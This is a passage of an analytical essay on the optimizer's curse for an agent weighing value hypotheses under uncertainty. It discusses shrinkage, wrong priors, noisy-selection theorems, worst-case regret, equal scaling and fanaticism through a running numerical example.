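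Russell separates two problems that planning for errors might solve. The practical one arises when donors have to choose between mosquito nets, whose effects they understand well, and a speculative project with a small estimated chance of a vast benefit. Nobody has tailored the speculative benefit to beat the discount, so a large enough discount can settle the choice. The running example is a case of this kind. A 360-fold cut put A ahead of C, but a 30-fold cut did not.

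The other problem is that the mugger can name any reward he likes. In Russell's model, the discount depends on Pascal's estimate of the probability and not on the size of the reward. The discount is always finite, so a large enough reward can always overcome it. In GiveWell's model, a larger claim comes with a larger error, so the mugger can't win by raising his offer.

Whether larger stakes estimates are also noisier determines which of these is closer to an agent with value hypotheses. If C's error stays at 2 decades at any estimate, expected stakes keep rising with the estimate. Under the wider prior they rise only tenfold for each hundred-thousandfold increase in the estimate, but a hypothesis with a high enough estimate will always win. Suppose instead that the error in decades equals the estimate's distance from the prior median, so an estimate 3 decades above the median has an error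 of 3 decades. Expected stakes then peak at about 218, for an estimate near 4,700, and fall back toward the prior mean of 142 as the estimate grows further. C beats A at the peak, with a product of 10.9 against 7.5, and loses once its estimate is more than about 42 decades above the median.

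## When the prior over stakes is unknown or wrong

Shrinkage works on average if the prior accurately describes how stakes vary. An agent with an inaccurate prior can follow the procedure exactly and still misjudge the stakes, and nobody has a tested prior over the stakes of value hypotheses. Critics of the Bayesian remedy have focused on this weakness, and computer scientists have looked for selection rules that need less information.

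### A guarantee that holds for any prior

Smith and Winkler's result that choosing by posterior means leads to no expected disappointment holds for any prior. In an online discussion of the optimizer's curse, one commenter argued that this makes the result weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that an agent's forecasts agree with its own beliefs. For the forecasts to agree with the world too, the true values must come from the agent's prior.

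The commenter illustrated this with coins. Suppose eight coins are fair and a ninth lands heads 70% of the time, and an agent wants the coin most likely to land heads. The agent knows the ninth coin's bias but nothing about the others, so for each of them it treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then flips each coin twice. Any of the eight that lands heads both times gets a posterior mean of 75%, which beats the ninth coin's 70%. This happens to at least one of them 90% of the time, so the agent picks the best coin only 10% of the time, compared with 11% if it chose at random.

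Another commenter replied that the example relies on information the agent lacks. Most coins are close to fair, and an agent that knew this would have started with a prior concentrated near 1/2 and chosen well. This is a good answer for coins, because people have plenty of experience with them, but it helps less with stakes, where the agent has no similar experience.

The running example shows how much a wrong prior can cost. Suppose again that the agent has only A and C to choose from, that A's product is known to be 6, and that C's stakes have a median of 10 and an estimate with an error of 2 decades. The average true product of the chosen hypothesis depends on both the true spread of C's stakes and the spread that the agent assumes:

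| True spread | Uses the raw estimate | Assumes 0.5 decades | Assumes 1 decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 decades | 4.6 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 decade | 9.13 | 6.0 | 9.15 |

An agent whose prior is too wide does slightly worse than one that doesn't shrink at all. The wide prior makes very high stakes seem plausible, so the agent serves C whenever its estimate is above 62, whereas an agent using raw estimates does so only above 120. The agent with the wide prior expects 8.6 on average and gets 4.3, so shrinkage hasn't removed the disappointment. An agent whose prior is too narrow almost never serves C, and gives up a third of what it could have achieved.

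*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts that priors will be too wide more often than too narrow, because people express ignorance by spreading their beliefs out. It suggests Smith and Winkler's hierarchical model as a partial fix. In this example, though, a prior that is too wide is the less harmful mistake. It loses 1.7 when the true spread is 0.5 decades, while one that is too narrow loses 3.1 when the true spread is 1 decade. An agent choosing between them should pick the wider prior unless it is more than about 65% sure that the narrower one is right.

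### Searching for flaws in the correction

Yudkowsky objects that the Bayesian remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect knowledge of how large the errors are. If either has a large flaw somewhere, an agent that searches a wide enough space will tend to find it, for the same reason that it finds errors in the original estimates.

Misjudging the size of an estimate's error can change the agent's choice. With the narrower prior, the agent cuts C's estimate from 10,000 to 28 because it knows the estimate has an error of 2 decades. If it thought the error was less than about 0.73 decades (a factor of 5), it would serve C.

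We can see the effect of a wider search by dividing C's 5% probability equally among many speculative hypotheses, each with true stakes of 10 and an error of 2 decades. The agent has the narrower prior and judges the size of the error correctly for nine-tenths of these hypotheses. For the other tenth, it thinks the error is only 0.3 decades. A's estimate is still 10.

| Speculative hypotheses | Probability of each | Chance that at least one beats A |
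|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 24% |

The winner is almost always one of the misjudged hypotheses. Even in the first row, a correctly judged hypothesis would need an estimate of about $10^{33}$ to win. Shrinkage has removed the ordinary errors, so the agent now selects for mistakes about how large the errors are, much as Yudkowsky predicts.

However, the chance levels off at about a quarter, because the hypotheses share a fixed amount of probability. When there are more of them, each needs a larger overestimate to win. Plans don't have this limit, since an agent can consider a million of them without making any less valuable. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore stronger against an AI that searches over plans than against one that chooses among value hypotheses, provided the second AI doesn't increase the total probability each time it adds a hypothesis.

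### When an extreme estimate is a bad sign

The agent can also allow for doubt about the size of its errors. Denrell and Liu (2012) examined what such doubt implies in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. If some candidates' results depend much more on luck than others', the most extreme results come mainly from the candidates who depend more on luck. Someone who picks the top performer may then predictably pick the wrong one. The imaginary health trials described earlier, where a result of 5 implied lower quality than a result of 3, follow the same pattern.

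Someone who recommended the paper to effective altruists wondered whether the effect disappears if the agent knows which results are unreliable. The strange part of the effect is that expected stakes can fall as the estimate rises. With normal errors, this can happen only if the agent has to judge the estimate's reliability from the estimate itself. If the agent already knows the typical size of C's error, a higher estimate always implies higher expected stakes, though perhaps only slightly higher.

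Suppose the agent thinks that C's error is equally likely to be 0.3 or 2 decades, and that it has the narrower prior:

| Estimate of C's stakes | Chance that the error is 0.3 decades | Expected stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 13 |
| 100 | 48% | 42 |
| 180 | 30% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 30 |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | 28 |

An estimate of 10,000 gives the agent less reason to serve C than an estimate of 100 does. Under this prior, true stakes of 10,000 are so rare that the estimate almost certainly came from the unreliable method. C's product peaks at about 2.3, so the agent serves A.

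With the wider prior, this protection mostly disappears. An estimate of 10,000 then implies expected stakes of about 860, and C ranks first with a product of 43. Expected stakes level off at a little over 900 for somewhat higher estimates and barely fall after that. An extreme estimate is strong evidence of unreliability only if the agent is already confident that extreme stakes are rare, so the agent still needs to know something about the prior.

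### Whether anyone could have such a prior

Chris Smith, a former GiveWell research analyst who was the main contact for its cost-effectiveness analyses, thinks the Bayesian remedy is usually unworkable because the data needed to build the prior don't exist. Smith also doesn't accept that ignorance must always be expressed as a probability distribution. On this view, the remedy is a "wrong-way reduction", the term Meaningness' *Wrong-way reductions* uses for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is even harder to solve. Here, the messy problem is choosing a charity under deep uncertainty, and the tidy one is finding the correct prior over the effects of all charities, which nobody knows how to do.

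Chris Smith's main example is mass treatment for intestinal worms. Light infections with some species have no obvious symptoms, so the case for treating them rests on extrapolating from a study in an area with much heavier infections and additional kinds of worm. GiveWell applied many discounts and probabilities to account for these differences, and Smith doubts that anyone can do this reliably. Someone with less faith in models might have asked experts how valuable it is to treat light infections, and then funded something else.

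GiveWell conceded much of this in its reply. Its staff had looked for a way to adjust their models for the optimizer's curse and found nothing promising. Instead, they gave little weight to small differences in estimated cost-effectiveness, asked a senior adviser to reassess the evidence independently, talked to sceptical researchers and paid for studies that might prove them wrong.

Other readers defended explicit probabilities. One argued that anyone can specify a prior, and that a shaky probability differs from a solid one in how readily new evidence should change it. Without probabilities, there is also no way to say how large the correction for the curse should be. The same reader pointed out that the alternatives have similar curses. Chris Smith, for example, recommends using several models, but if a donor picks the charity that does well under the most models, that charity has probably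 been lucky in the choice of models.

This last reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the curses are equally bad. A count of models can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand, as C's stakes estimate can. Using several models therefore limits the damage from any one wrong estimate, though it also limits the influence of a correct one.

Value hypotheses are a harder case than charities. There are too few of them to estimate how widely their stakes vary, and the whole allocation can depend on whether we judge C to belong in the same class as A and B.

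Feedback may also fail to correct an overestimate of the stakes. GiveWell could pay for a better study of deworming, but an agent that serves C for a century may learn a great deal about how to serve C without learning how much doing so matters. A commenter on Chris Smith's essay feared that this lack of feedback would make the curse worse over time for projects aimed at the distant future. Such projects look best because their estimates are so uncertain, which encourages donors to look for more of them, and the larger pool then contains larger errors.

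Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives a reason to think that ordinary moral argument can't supply the missing evidence. An amplification of a moral theory is a theory that differs from it only in having higher stakes. Philosophers usually judge moral theories by their verdicts and explanations, which a theory shares with its amplifications. Baker concludes that we have little but raw intuition for choosing between them, and that intuition can't rule out every amplification with enormous stakes.

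This applies most directly to the view that value has an absolute scale. If C's stakes depend on facts, or if C shares a peg with A, the agent can at least check its factual estimates.

An agent that can't settle on one prior can still find out where its choice would change. With a median of 10, it would switch from A to C at a spread of about 0.85 decades. With a spread of 0.5 decades, it would switch at a median of about 57 for C. The agent doesn't need the exact prior if it can say with confidence which side of these points it is on. One commenter suggested also favouring options whose value depends less on the prior. That would favour A, whose product is nearly the same with either prior, while C's is about twelve times as large with the wider one. But this would be a preference for safety over expected value, and the agent would need a reason for it beyond the optimizer's curse.

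### Rules that use only the size of the errors

In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that knows how noisy each estimate is but not how the true values are distributed. There are $n$ boxes, each containing a reward drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The agent sees an estimate of each reward, with normal errors whose standard deviations $\sigma_i$ it knows, and opens one box. The problem comes from online advertising, where a company must estimate how often people will click each advertisement and has much more data about some than others.

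Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved that opening the box with the highest estimate can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose each of 1,000 boxes contains 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and nothing otherwise, so a box is worth 1 on average. About 41 of the boxes have extremely noisy estimates, and the rest have exact ones. An agent that opens the best of the exact boxes gets about 616 on average. An agent that opens the box with the highest estimate almost always picks a noisy one, and provably gets at most 4 on average. The gap grows in proportion to the number of boxes.

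An agent can penalize noise by choosing the box with the highest value of $y_i - c\,\sigma_i$, where $y_i$ is the estimate and $c$ is a fixed number. Earlier work had shown that a small penalty improves on no penalty, but Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved that this rule can also fail badly, even if the agent sees the estimates before it picks $c$. Their counterexample has one box with no noise, a small group with moderate noise and a large group with heavy noise. The best choice is in the group with moderate noise, but the agent opens a box with heavy noise if $c$ is small and the box with no noise, which is no better than average, if $c$ is large.

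The proof of this second result needs an extremely large number of boxes. The group with moderate noise has $n^{1/5626}$ members, so $n$ has to be about $10^{1,693}$ for the group to have even two. A fixed penalty might also fail with far fewer boxes, but the theorem doesn't establish that it does.

The rule that Azizzadenesheli and colleagues recommend is to ignore the noisiest boxes altogether. The difficulty is to know where to draw the line, because whether an error of 10 is large depends on whether rewards are typically around 1 or around 1,000. They solve this by choosing the line at random. The agent draws a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, keeps the fraction $\alpha$ of boxes with the least noise, and opens the one with the highest estimate. If a share $c$ of the boxes is quiet enough, the agent gets on average at least

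$$\frac{c^2}{20}$$

of what it would get if it could see every reward. (This $c$ is a share of the boxes, not the penalty above.) With 1,000 boxes, "quiet enough" means an error below about a nineteenth of the best reward one would expect among the quiet boxes. The rule works because there is a reasonable chance that $\alpha$ falls a little below $c$, in which case the agent keeps many quiet boxes and no noisy ones. The agent only has to know the order of the boxes from quietest to noisiest.

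The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. If half the boxes are quiet, it ensures only 1/80 of the best possible reward, although typical results could be much better. When nearly all the boxes are very noisy, no rule can help much. For some distributions of rewards, even an agent that knows the distribution does little better than picking at random.

Applied to the three hypotheses, with errors in decades, the random cutoff excludes C two-thirds of the time, because A and B are equally quiet and make up two-thirds of the options. The theorem doesn't cover this use, since it is about rewards in ordinary units with additive errors, but the rule itself is easy to follow. A penalty on the logarithmic scale is just as easy. The table applies both to the original estimates, where A's raw product is 6 and C's is 500, and assumes that A's and B's true stakes are 10:

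| Rule | Hypothesis served | Value if C's true stakes are 10 | Value if C's true stakes are 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw product | C | 0.5 | 500 |
| Subtract one standard deviation of the error | C | 0.5 | 500 |
| Subtract two standard deviations | A | 6 | 6 |
| Random cutoff | A two-thirds of the time, C one-third | 4.2 | 171 |

The agent switches from C to A at a penalty of 1.13 standard deviations, and the estimates don't show whether a penalty of 1 or 2 is better. The random cutoff avoids the worst result in both columns, but it loses two-thirds of the value if C's stakes are real. If the agent considers only the two possibilities in the table, it maximizes expected value by serving C every time when it gives the higher one more than about a 1.1% chance, and by serving A every time when it gives it less. Randomizing is a hedge for an agent that can't tell whether its probability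 is above or below that threshold.

### Guarding against the worst case

Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, assume even less. The agent knows the distribution of each error, but the true values can be anything and need not come from a common distribution. A rule's score is its average loss under the true values that make that loss largest.

By this standard, choosing the highest estimate can again be arbitrarily bad, even with two options and unbiased errors. Suppose one option is worth exactly 0. The estimate for the other is 1 too low 90% of the time and between 1 and about 3,000 too high the other 10%, with the errors averaging zero. If the second option is really worth just under 1, its estimate is below 0 nine times in ten, so an agent that picks the higher estimate rejects it that often and loses about 0.9 on average. If the agent adds 0.8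 to the estimate before comparing, its average loss is never more than 0.18.

In this case the agent chooses the noisy option too rarely, which is the opposite of the problem with C. But the agent would also choose C too rarely if C's estimate were unbiased in ordinary units, because such an estimate is usually far too low. If C's stakes were high, an agent that took the estimate at face value would often fail to recognize that.

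Mahdian and colleagues found a general rule of this kind. The agent shifts each estimate by an amount that depends only on the shape of that estimate's own error distribution, then picks the option with the highest shifted estimate. The rule's worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best that any rule can achieve. They proved a factor of 24 for two options when the value of one is known exactly, and 57,000 in general, so the result is more informative about how the loss scales than about its size.

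When an error is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given amount, the shift is zero. Choosing the highest estimate is then within the same constant factor of the best rule, however unequal the errors are. The errors in the boxes example were also symmetric, but the highest estimate was a terrible guide there because the agent knew that all the boxes came from one distribution, which made a noisy box very unlikely to be better than the best of 959 exact ones. If the true values can be anything, the noisy option may really be as good as it looks, and no rule can safely ignore it. The agent therefore has grounds for shrinking C's estimate only if it believes that C's stakes resemble those of other hypotheses.

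Worst-case reasoning can even favour C. If A's product is exactly 6 and losses are measured in decades (factors of ten), a scale on which C's errors are symmetric, the agent serves the hypothesis with the higher raw product, which is C. Its average loss is then at most 0.34 decades, or a factor of 2.2, whatever C's stakes are. If it always served A, its loss would have no upper limit.

The result is more extreme in ordinary units, where the agent can lose at most 6 by wrongly serving C but can lose any amount by wrongly serving A. If it serves C whenever the estimate is above some cutoff, the cutoff with the smallest worst-case loss is about 0.03. An agent that minimizes its worst-case loss would therefore serve C on an estimate of 1, even though C's raw product would be only 0.05. Minimizing worst-case loss protects against errors in stakes only if something else limits how large the stakes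 can be.

### Equal scaling as complete shrinkage

If the agent shrinks every estimate of the stakes all the way to its prior mean, and the prior is the same for every hypothesis, the mixture ranks the hypotheses by probability alone, and the agent serves A. Equal scaling, which gives every hypothesis the same range from worst to best, produces the same ranking because it is the limit of shrinkage, where all information about stakes is discarded.

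An agent could also go part of the way by raising every stakes estimate to some power $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the raw estimates, and a power of 0 is equal scaling. C then beats A if

$$0.05 \times 10{,}000^{\beta} > 0.60 \times 10^{\beta}$$

which holds for any $\beta$ above 0.36. Treating all the estimates alike means that the agent has to discard nearly two-thirds of what it knows about A's stakes, on the logarithmic scale, to protect itself from the error in C's. Shrinkage can keep most of A's estimate and little of C's.

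Armstrong recommends equal scaling for a different reason, to stop an agent from favouring reward functions that are easy to satisfy. He thinks it removes this problem entirely, although every standard method introduces small distortions. A commenter on his post observed that once every reward runs from 0 to 1, any remaining difference in scale is equivalent to a change in the agent's probabilities. Choosing equal scaling therefore means treating the probabilities as already including everything the agent wants to take into account.

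Giving two hypotheses equal ranges is reasonable when they have no common unit. Beth, who cannot compare pleasure with accomplishment, loses no information by doing so. MacAskill and colleagues likewise propose a form of equal scaling for theories that each have their own scale but can't be compared with one another.

Their version, called variance voting, rescales each hypothesis so that its values across the available options have a variance of 1. This can produce the distortions Armstrong mentions. Suppose the agent has one plan that serves A, one that serves B and one that serves C. Each hypothesis gives its own plan a score of 1 and the others 0, so all three have equal influence before the agent applies its probabilities. If the agent then thinks of seven more plans that serve C just as well as the first, the standard deviation of C's scores becomes 0.4, while A's and B's are 0.3. After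 rescaling, C has only three-quarters as much influence as A or B, even though its importance hasn't changed.

Baker considers whether this kind of scaling could keep the mixture rule from being fanatical. It does stop an unlikely theory with enormous stakes from dominating, but Baker thinks the drawback is too great, because the agent then ignores differences in stakes altogether. Someone might, for example, find two outlooks equally plausible. One is Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give up a great deal to help those in need. The other is Dudeism, a joke religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches that life is short and people should take it easy. Singer's view has much more at stake, so it seems that this person should put much more effort into helping others than into taking it easy, but equal scaling gives the two outlooks the same influence.

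Under equal scaling, an agent with C among its hypotheses loses 494 units if C's stakes really are 10,000. Unlike shrinkage, equal scaling also gives the agent no reason to investigate the true stakes, because learning them would not change its choice.

A less drastic option is to limit how much any theory can have at stake. Baker tests this with the function $U(x) = 100\tanh(x/100)$, which is close to $x$ for small values and never exceeds 100. In the running example, this leaves A with a product of 5.98, lowers B's slightly to 5.21 and cuts C's from 500 to 5.0. The agent serves A, and no overestimate of C's stakes can change that. But the limit also hides real differences in stakes. In Baker's example, one theory has a 49% probability and stakes of 100,000, and another has a 51% probability and stakes of 10,000. The function reduces both stakes to about 100, so the agent follows the second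 theory, even though the first is almost as probable and has ten times the stakes.

Baker doubts that any rule based on maximizing an expectation can respond to stakes without becoming fanatical. Shrinkage can keep noisy estimates of stakes from dominating the decision. But if the agent knew that C's stakes were 10,000, shrinkage wouldn't stop C from determining the agent's choice, even if C were one-tenth as probable as it is now. A better prior can't settle whether that result is acceptable, because the question is about expected value itself.

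Adopting a limit doesn't settle the question, because the agent should also be unsure whether the limit is right. Baker imagines weighing the two rules against each other as if they were moral theories. As a theory's stakes rise, the choice matters much more under the rule without a limit, but hardly any more under the rule with one. If the agent added up how much the choice matters under each rule, weighted by its confidence in that rule, a large enough estimate of C's stakes would again decide the choice. Baker notes that there is not yet an accepted theory of how to settle this kind of uncertainty. One possible reply is that an agent should follow the correct decision rule even if it doesn't know which rule that is.
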